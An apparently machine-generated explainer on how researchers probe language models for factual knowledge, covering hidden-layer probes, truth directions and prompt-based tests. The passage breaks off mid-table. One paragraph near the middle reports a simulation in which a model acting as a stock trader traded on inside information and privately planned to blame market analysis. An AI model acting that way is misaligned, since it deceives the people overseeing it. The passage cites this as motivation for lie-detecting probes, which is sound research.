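# Probing what language models know: hidden-layer probes, factual recall, and why locating knowledge does not explain generation

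## What a language model is, and what it could mean for it to know a fact

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A chatbot built on such a model writes by picking one of these words or fragments, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations, until the model predicts text well. Although nobody enters facts into the program one by one, a trained model will usually complete the sentence about France with "Paris".

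Researchers want to know what lies behind such an answer. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the question to a 2019 proposal that language models might serve as knowledge bases, which anyone could query in ordinary language. The question also has practical importance. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fact a model holds but does not state could improve its answers if someone could bring it out, and could also surface when its developers least want it to.

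### Tokens, and two kinds of model

Models operate on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. A model can assign a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Models that follow this scheme process text from left to right. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls them autoregressive, and today's chatbots use them.

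A masked model instead fills gaps in a text, using the text on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained the best-known one, *BERT*, to restore 15% of the tokens in each training passage, picked at random. They hid 80% of the picked tokens behind a placeholder, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. They did not hide them all because the placeholder does not occur in the tasks for which people later adapt the model.

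Much of the early work on factual knowledge used BERT, with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT fills gaps well but was not designed to write continuous text, so a result about how it holds a fact needs to be tested again before it is applied to generation. Word order also matters more in a left-to-right model, where the computation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The word "capital" can affect what the model computes at "France" in "The capital of France is", but not in "France has as its capital the city of", where it comes after "France".

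### Layers, heads and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. A token's hidden state after a given layer is its vector at that point, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. The smaller of the two BERT models has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, has 96 layers.

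*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it, and the stream itself does no processing.

Attention heads and MLP modules both add to a token's hidden state. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each available token a weight, combines their hidden states in proportion to the weights, transforms the result and adds it at the current position. Separate sets of parameters determine which tokens a head copies from and what it copies. An MLP module, also called a feed-forward module, transforms each token's hidden state separately and adds the result.

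Each layer's MLP module contains neurons, 3,072 of them in the smaller BERT. Each neuron has one activation value per token. If h is the vector that enters the module, neuron u has the activation n_u = g(h · k_u), where k_u is the neuron's list of input weights and g is a simple non-linear function. The module then adds the sum of all n_u v_u to the token's vector, where v_u is the output vector of neuron u. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that many researchers interpret k_u as detecting a pattern and v_u as the content that the neuron contributes when the pattern is present. A neuron that responded to France and added a vector favouring "Paris" would look much like a database entry, so it is understandable that people looked for facts in these neurons.

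After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary entry by comparing the final token's hidden state with that entry's vector. Since the hidden state is a sum and the comparison is linear, the score for "Paris" is also a sum, with a separate term for each head and each MLP module (leaving aside a rescaling step). Ferrando and colleagues use these terms to measure how much each component contributes directly. This measure excludes indirect contributions. For example, a head in layer 20 may raise the score for "Paris" only because an MLP module in layer 5 supplied the information it copies.

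### From scores to words

The softmax function turns the scores into the next-token distribution. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature, 1 by default. Suppose only three tokens were possible, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 2 for "home". At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Paris" rises to about 98%.

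A separate procedure, decoding, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and in this example it would produce "Lyon" about one time in nine. Some variants discard improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove "home" and keep the other two. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling after experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which searching for the most probable text produced endless repetition and unrestricted sampling produced incoherent text. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact, because the right answer may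 have had the highest probability and still not have been drawn.

### One fact on its way through the model

Researchers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They use a template such as "The capital of … is" to turn a list of triples into prompts, then check the model's answers against the objects. This format makes grading easy, but it leaves out most of what people ordinarily count as knowledge, such as knowing how to do something.

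*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces how a model processes prompts of this form by replacing internal values and recording the effect on the answer. Two steps produced most of the behaviour. First, MLP modules, especially the earliest ones, built up the hidden state at the country's name. Then seven attention heads in layers 14 to 21 copied information from that position to the last token, "is", and raised the score of the capital. Four of these heads also copied information in two unrelated tasks, so they cannot be specific to geography.

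That picture dates from 2023. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested four model architectures on eight families of prompts and found a consistent order at the last token. The relation, such as "capital of", begins to affect the output in the middle layers, and the particular answer begins to affect it only in the late layers.

### Four meanings of "the model knows this"

Someone who writes that a model knows the capital of France may be making any of four claims.

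| Term | The claim | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | One can recover the fact from the model's hidden states or parameters | Train a probe, a classifier that takes the frozen model's hidden states as input |
| Elicited | At least one prompt brings out the answer | Try many prompts, or find a learned prompt by optimisation |
| Used | Some internal component or state has a causal effect on the answer | Alter it and see whether the answer changes |
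| Reliably expressed | The model gives the answer in its own output, however one asks | Ask in many different wordings |

Suppose an imaginary country, Marovia, has Delsk as its capital and Port Anselm as its largest city, and both cities appear often in a model's training text. A researcher trains a probe on other countries to tell right capitals from wrong ones, and for Marovia the probe picks Delsk. The model nevertheless completes "The capital of Marovia is" with "Port Anselm". When the researcher deletes the information the probe relied on from the hidden state, the output stays the same. So the fact is encoded, but the model neither uses that information for this prompt nor expresses the fact.

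A colleague tries other wordings and finds that "Marovia's parliament sits in" produces "Delsk". This prompt elicits the fact, though the model is still far from expressing it reliably. The prompt would have worked even if the probe had failed, for instance because it was applied to a layer too early for the answer to have formed.

The colleague then switches off one neuron, and "Delsk" disappears from the output. Further tests show that the neuron responds whenever a place name should come next and raises the probability of all city names alike. So the model uses the neuron to produce the answer, but nobody could tell from the neuron that the answer is Delsk.

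Some months later the developers train the model on Marovian news until it answers "Delsk" to all fifty wordings of the question. Switching off the neuron identified in the earlier test no longer changes the answers, because other neurons now perform its function.

Real models show gaps of this kind. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct phrasings and three wrong ones there are six pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly gives a knowledge score of 5/6. The same formula applies whether the answer scores come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. They tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 on about 1,700 questions. In 9% of cases, the probe ranked the correct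 answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples.

A model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted facts they had memorised, and found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

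Even consistent answers may not count as knowledge, since some philosophers hold that a belief must also fit with its consequences. Fierro and colleagues tested this requirement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which affirmed that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. On the strict definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On a looser one, which requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions, it does. The same team asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether present models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes crediting models with tacit knowledge, meaning a structure inside the system that causes and explains its performance.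 This comes closest to the third claim in the table. None of these definitions is generally accepted, so it helps to state the test along with the claim.

### What an explanation of generation would have to deliver

All four claims could be true of Paris without explaining how the model comes to write the word. Elhage and colleagues compare the aim of their research to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. By that standard, an explanation has to set out the steps from prompt to output and correctly predict what will and will not change when someone alters a step.

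For example, one can test the two-step account of "The capital of France is" by replacing the hidden state at "France" with the one at "Italy" from a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the account is right, the answer should change to "Rome" when the swap comes after the MLP modules have processed the state at "France" but before the heads copy from it. If the swap comes after the last of those heads, the answer should stay "Paris".

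*MicroLens* (2026) cites an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first forming an internal representation of "Texas". When researchers replaced that representation with one for "California", the answer became "Sacramento". The correct answer alone would not have revealed this intermediate step. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, *MicroLens* could read the state before the capital in 92% of the American examples. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of examples, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital.

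*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that a model can retrieve the same fact through several different sets of layers. This makes the predictions harder, because removing a step the model normally uses may change nothing, and a complete account would have to predict that too. It would also have to cover more than a single word, since in longer texts each token chosen during decoding becomes part of the input for the next.

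Researchers disagree about how much their methods can show about what a model knows. One view is that knowledge is whatever a classifier can read from the hidden layers. Another is that it is whatever the right prompt brings out, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A third is that particular neurons and layers store facts, and that changing them can change an answer. A fourth is that none of this explains how the model produces text.

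## The view that knowledge is what a classifier can read from the hidden layers

Some researchers equate a language model's knowledge with what a classifier can read from its hidden layers. Their data are the model's hidden states, which anyone who can run the model on their own computer can save. If a simple classifier can tell from a hidden state that a verb is in the past tense, or that a statement is true, they conclude that the model encodes the tense or the truth. This method, called probing, became popular in work on image recognition. Researchers later applied it to grammar and then to facts.

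### How to train a probe

To study whether a model encodes the truth of simple statements, a researcher first collects statements that she can label, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Lyon is the capital of France" (false). She freezes the model's parameters, because otherwise training could change the hidden states to suit the probe. She then runs each statement through the model and saves the hidden state of one token, often the last, after a chosen layer. She trains the probe on these vectors and their labels, and tests it on statements that she kept out of the training data. She repeats the procedure for other layers to see where accuracy rises.

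A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels. For a property with several possible values, the probe computes a score for each value and applies the softmax function.

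Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the table below uses only two to show the calculation. Training the classifier on the first four statements gives w = (−1, 1) and b = −0.5. The last two statements, about the imaginary country of Marovia and its capital Delsk, test the classifier.

| Statement | Label | h | w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (1, 3) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
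| Rome is the capital of Italy | true | (3, 5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | (2, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Milan is the capital of Italy | false | (4, 3) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Delsk is the capital of Marovia | true (test) | (2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Port Anselm is the capital of Marovia | false (test) | (3, 3) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The probe has learned to use the second number in h minus the first, which is 2 for both true training statements and −1 for both false ones. Neither number separates true from false by itself, since the first is 1 or 3 for the true statements and 2 or 4 for the false ones, and the second is 3 for one statement of each kind. The probe also gets both test statements right, though with less confidence.

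The test statements are essential because a linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 training examples, even a random one. High accuracy on the training data is therefore very weak evidence of what the hidden states encode.

### Why researchers prefer simple probes

A large neural network used as a probe could work out a sentence's grammar from the words alone, so its success would tell us little about the model. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) explains that researchers usually give probes few parameters so that the probes don't "dig" for information. Linear probes are also easy to train, because the usual training objective has no local minima where training could get stuck.

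Another reason for this view is that a linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as a neuron in a transformer's MLP module. If the probe can read a property from a hidden state, a later neuron could in principle read it in a single step.

A linear probe will miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so some researchers have used small neural networks as probes. But even a linear probe learns from labelled examples. Researchers therefore also run control tasks to check how much of its success comes from the probe's own training.

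### From photographs to sentences

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes as a general tool for studying neural networks and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a model. They worked with networks that classify images. In one of these, ResNet-50, they trained a probe on the output of each of 16 successive blocks of layers. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point.

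Alain and Bengio argue that layers change the form of the information in a photograph, though they cannot add any that was missing from the pixels. Their example is a photograph of a lion printed as computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person could not decode it quickly enough to escape the lion. A probe therefore measures how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract information that may have been present all along.

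They also found that layers can improve a probe's accuracy before any training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the randomly initialised layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Researchers therefore need to compare the trained model with an untrained one before attributing a probe's success to training.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for language in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They studied encoders that compress a whole sentence into one vector, most of which transformers have since replaced. For each of ten properties, they trained a probe, a small neural network, on 100,000 sentences from books and tested it on 10,000 others. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy for one type of encoder, before the encoder was trained and after it had learned to translate English into German, and for the plain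 average of each sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order.

| What the probe had to tell | Always guessing the most common answer | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence (six bands) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
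| Its sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Whether two adjacent words have traded places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| Whether two clauses have traded places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |

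The 90.5% for tense is only slightly better than the result from averaging the word vectors, which works well because most sentences stick to one tense. In 95% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence. Training made more difference to properties that depend on sentence structure. Accuracy on the sequence of main phrases, for example, rose by ten percentage points. Training also made individual words harder to recover. Conneau and colleagues suggest that translation makes an encoder give up superficial details in favour of more abstract ones.

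### Grammar in BERT

With transformers, researchers can also ask at which layer a property becomes readable. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) did this for eight kinds of linguistic label in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, using frozen BERT models. When their probe labelled the relation between two phrases, it received only the hidden states of the words in those phrases, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

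They trained a series of probes for each task. The first saw only the initial word vectors, the next also saw layer 1, the next also layer 2, and so on up the stack. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer for a task is

Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

with both sums starting at layer 1. If layer 1 added six points, layer 2 three points and layer 5 one point, the expected layer would be (6 + 6 + 5) / 10 = 1.7.

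In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing programs ran separate modules in much the same order, which explains the paper's title. A second measure, based on the weight a probe placed on each layer when it could use all of them, gave the same order.

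The order holds only on average. For the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked. Much of the improvement came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. They also warn that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding one doesn't show how the model uses it.

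These probes recovered one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states encode entire parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is next to "was" in the sentence.

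Their structural probe is a matrix B that transforms hidden states so that distances between words match distances in the tree. The squared distance between words i and j is

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training chooses B to make these squared distances match, as closely as possible, the number of links between each pair of words in a set of sentences with known parse trees. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so they are two links apart. Suppose B places "chase" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. The predicted tree for a new sentence is the set of links that connects all its words with the smallest total distance.

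On the best layer of the larger BERT, this method recovered 82.5% of the links in the test sentences, ignoring their direction. Simply joining each word to the next recovered 48.9%. The same probe reached 59.8% on an untrained network that could combine information across the sentence. The transformation needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, although each hidden state had 1,024. BERT's training included no parse trees, so its lead over the untrained network is good evidence that it had learned considerable grammatical structure from text.

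Researchers still use the structural probe. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses it to trace how syntactic structure builds up across layers. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether structural probes find abstract syntax or rely on cues such as the distance between two words in a sentence. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the original work, Hewitt says that researchers may want to know whether a model has learned some phenomenon, but a probe can only show whether the model encodes it in a way that this probe can extract.

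### From grammar to truth

Someone who knows a language well can work out a sentence's grammar from its words, but the words "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" don't show whether the statement is true. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones on a subject absent from its training data, the obvious explanation is that it uses something the model learned about the world.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect such information in the hidden states. A model that has just processed "The sun orbits the Earth" can predict the following text better if its hidden states encode the error, because the writer may well go on to call the claim an old misconception. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the false statements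 by giving one item another item's property, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

Their probe was a small three-layer neural network. Each time, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements look like in the topics it was trained on. With OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the probe did best on layer 20, where its accuracy averaged 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It did much better on cities (81%) than on animals (61%). Accuracy on the last layer averaged only 64%, perhaps because that layer is mostly used to choose the next token. A probe trained on BERT's representations of the same sentences reached 54%.

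Azaria and Mitchell also asked OPT-6.7b directly whether statements were true. It averaged only 54% accuracy, even after seeing several labelled statements from the same topic. The probe did much better, but OPT-6.7b had not been specially trained to follow instructions, and the format of the question may have caused some of its errors.

Supervised probes need someone to label statements as true or false, which is difficult when nobody is sure. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

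For each question, they write one version with the answer "Yes" and another with "No", and collect the hidden states for both. They subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, to stop the probe from simply detecting which word is there. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

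(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises low confidence. With p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. With 0.95 and 0.05, it falls to 0.0025.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can separate the statements into two groups without revealing which group is true. Other properties that differ between the two versions could also satisfy the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be the knowledge researchers want. According to Azaria and Mitchell, the method improved accuracy by only about four percentage points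 over asking the model directly.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) describes how later research on truth moved from small neural networks towards linear classifiers. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a linear classifier that requires almost no training. Its weights are the difference μ_T − μ_F, where μ_T is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ_F is the average for the false ones.

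In the example about capitals, the average hidden states are (2, 4) for the true statements and (3, 2) for the false ones, so the difference is (−1, 2). Multiplying the hidden states by this difference gives scores of 5 and 7 for the true training statements and 0 and 2 for the false ones. The score halfway between the two averages is 3.5. The Marovian statements score 4 and 3, so this probe also classifies both correctly, although its weights differ from the trained probe's. Training finds the weights that best separate the examples, so a trained probe may rely on an accidental feature of the data. The difference of means is less able to do this, but it still includes any feature that happens to be more common among the true statements.

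A probe can also estimate how much a model knows about a subject before anyone has made a statement about it. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva used a probe that reads the hidden states for the name of an entity, such as a person or a place. It predicts the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly, whereas a truth probe predicts a yes-or-no label. The predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy and with the factual accuracy of longer texts the models wrote about the same entities. A developer could use such an estimate to have a model look up a subject before writing about it.

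### Why training might produce a truth direction

Surprisingly, a single list of weights works for statements as different as "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome". Training rewards a model for predicting text, and much of the text it sees is false. To explain this, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects one falsehood can better predict what comes next. For instance, "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

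To check the premise, they used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each reported event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would both be false. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. That supports the premise, though the effect concerns very few pairs.

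They then built a simple artificial world in which each subject x has one correct attribute g(x), as France has Paris as its capital. Every training text consists of two pairs, each a subject followed by an attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If ρ is 0.8 and there are 20 attributes, a model that ignores the first pair should always give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20, or 81%. A model that checks the first pair can do better, giving the correct second attribute close to 100% when that pair is correct and 5% when it is wrong.

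As the number of possible attributes grows, the average saving per prediction approaches the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain it is whether a text is true. This limit is one bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer with one attention layer can check whether an attribute is correct for its subject. The first subject adds a vector in favour of its correct attribute and another that subtracts the subject. The attribute that actually appears subtracts itself and adds the subject it belongs to. These contributions largely cancel if the pair is correct, but if it is wrong, they remain and make the hidden state longer.

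Normalisation then rescales every hidden state to the same length. If the part of the state that predicts the second attribute has length 1, and the leftovers from a wrong pair have length 2 at right angles to it, the whole state has length √5, or about 2.24. Rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the part that predicts the attribute to about 0.45. After a correct pair nothing shrinks, so the model predicts more confidently. Normalisation also creates the pattern that a probe can find. In the one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, a linear probe could separate true from false texts only after this step.

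Training went through two phases. In one experiment with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts, the model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training steps. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps, around the time the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair. When all the training texts were true, the signal did not appear in these experiments. Small transformers trained on English sentences about real facts went through the same two phases.

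The team also used Llama-3-8B to test the account's predictions about existing models. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of μ_T − μ_F to the hidden states in one layer tended to raise the correct answer's probability again.

These results make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that large models learn to encode truth in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe it as one mechanism and probably not the only one. They trained each small transformer on a single type of fact, so they haven't explained why one direction should encode truth in both arithmetic and geography. In their artificial world, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, so a model that learned this way could encode a popular misconception as true.

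### The strongest case for reading the hidden layers

Most of the grammatical information in a hidden state was already in the prompt, so critics can object that finding it there is trivial. But the structural probe recovered far fewer links from an untrained network that processed the same words, which means training must have put the information into a form that a very simple reader can use. The same objection is even weaker for truth, since the prompt alone doesn't reveal whether Oranjestad is in Aruba.

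The simplicity of the encoding matters too. A model could store the truth of a statement across 4,096 numbers in countless ways, most of them useless to a linear probe. Yet Ravfogel and colleagues report that, for one type of fact, a linear classifier separates true from false statements in Llama-3-8B with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and last layers. Training is unlikely to have produced such a readable arrangement for no reason, although a probe alone can't show that the model uses it.

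Probes also avoid several ways in which a model's answers can misrepresent what it has learned. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model commits to each word before it has worked out the rest of the sentence. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a natural choice because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but it makes the sentence hard to finish correctly. An early version of GPT-4 continued by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, though it is the second largest. A model may also give a wrong answer because the correct one has many possible wordings that share the probability, while the wrong one has a single obvious wording. Neither problem affects a probe that scores a finished statement, which may help explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between what a probe ranked correctly and what the model produced.

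Finally, a model may have the right answer and deliberately give a different one. *Truth is Universal* describes a simulation in which a language model working as a stock trader acted on inside information. In its private notes, the model wrote that it was best to attribute the decision to market analysis. A probe that worked reliably in such situations would be far more useful than asking the model what happened, although truth probes have often failed on kinds of statement missing from their training data.

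## The view that knowledge is what the right prompt brings out

A probe uses a separately trained classifier to turn hidden states into answers, but a language model already turns its hidden states into words whenever it makes a prediction. Some researchers therefore test what a model knows by prompting it. On their view, a model knows that Paris is the capital of France if some prompt leads it to predict "Paris". A bad prompt can fail to bring out a fact that the model knows, so much of their work has gone into finding better prompts.

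### Facts as sentences with a gap

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the gap in a sentence that expresses the fact. Their test, LAMA, mostly uses fact triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence), with one handwritten template per relation, such as "X was born in ___". In this example, the model passes if it ranks "Florence" above every other candidate for the gap.

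The six models they compared had vocabularies ranging from about 30,000 tokens for BERT to about 800,000 for an older model. A right answer has more competitors in a larger vocabulary, so they ranked only the 21,000 or so tokens that all the models shared. Some questions, such as which country borders Honduras, have several right answers. When they tested for one, they aimed to remove the others from the ranking. The main score, precision at 1, is the share of facts for which the expected answer ranks first. They computed it for each relation and then averaged the results.

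The facts came from four sources. The table gives precision at 1, as a percentage, for the larger BERT model and two kinds of comparison.

| Source | Facts | Always giving the most common answer | A system that reads text | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE: places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx: 41 relations from the database Wikidata | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
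| ConceptNet: common sense, such as what birds have | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
| SQuAD: quiz-like questions rewritten as sentences with a gap | 305 | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

For the first two sources, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with a relation extractor, a program that turns sentences into triples. They gave the extractor Wikipedia sentences that stated the facts in question, and credited it with the right answer even if it attached the right relation to the wrong subject. BERT-large did about as well without any text to consult. For SQuAD, they compared BERT-large with DrQA, a program that searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer, and DrQA did much better.

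BERT-large matched the relation extractor, which was a striking result in 2019, but on T-REx it scored only ten percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. Its score also depended heavily on the kind of relation. It got 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and 24.3% on relations where both subjects and objects can have several partners, such as "shares border with". Petroni and colleagues add that BERT may have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences they appeared in.

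### Why a wrong answer proves little

Some of BERT-large's errors look like failures of the test. It completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs", but the expected answer was "dog". It gave "Labour" as the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, but the expected answer was "Labor".

Even a plainly wrong answer may be due to the prompt's wording, so a score from prompting is a lower bound on what the model knows, provided that the right answers are not lucky guesses. Suppose one prompt draws out 310 of 1,000 facts. The model can produce at least those 310, but the result reveals little about the other 690. If a second prompt draws out 90 of those, the lower bound rises to 400, and further failed prompts cannot reduce it.

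Petroni and colleagues accepted this limit, arguing that a conventional database is just as strict. If it stores a relation under the name "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing. But a database has a manual that lists the names of its relations, and a language model doesn't. A fact may have appeared in the model's training data only in sentences very different from the researcher's template.

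Because prompt scores are only a lower bound on what a model knows, they are also hard to compare across models. One model may score higher than another simply because the prompts suit it better. Prompting can't prove that a model lacks a fact, since an untried prompt might succeed, but each sensible prompt that fails makes it more likely that the model lacks the fact.

### Mining, paraphrasing and combining prompts

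In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound by finding better prompts automatically. Their first method mined Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields the prompt "X was born in Y". In "The capital of France is Paris", the important words come before both names, so they used the sentence's grammatical structure to extract "capital of X is Y".

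Their second method was to paraphrase a prompt by translating it into German and back. They made seven German versions, translated each into seven English ones, and kept the English versions to which the translation models assigned the highest probability.

To choose among the candidate prompts, they tried each one on about 950 facts per relation that did not appear in the test. The best single prompt for each relation raised accuracy on T-REx from 31.1% to 34.1% for the smaller BERT and from 32.3% to 39.4% for the larger one. Small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. Changing "X plays in Y position" to "X plays at Y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points, and changing "X is affiliated with the Y religion" to "X who converted to Y" raised accuracy on another by 60.

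Different prompts may work for different facts, so Jiang and colleagues also combined them. The simplest combination averages the log-probabilities that K prompts give to an answer y for a subject x:

s(y) = (1/K) Σ log P(y | x, promptᵢ)

Their example of DirectX, a Microsoft product, shows why this can help. The table lists BERT's log-probabilities for the right answer and the main competing answer.

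| Prompt | "Microsoft" | "Intel" |
|---|---|---|
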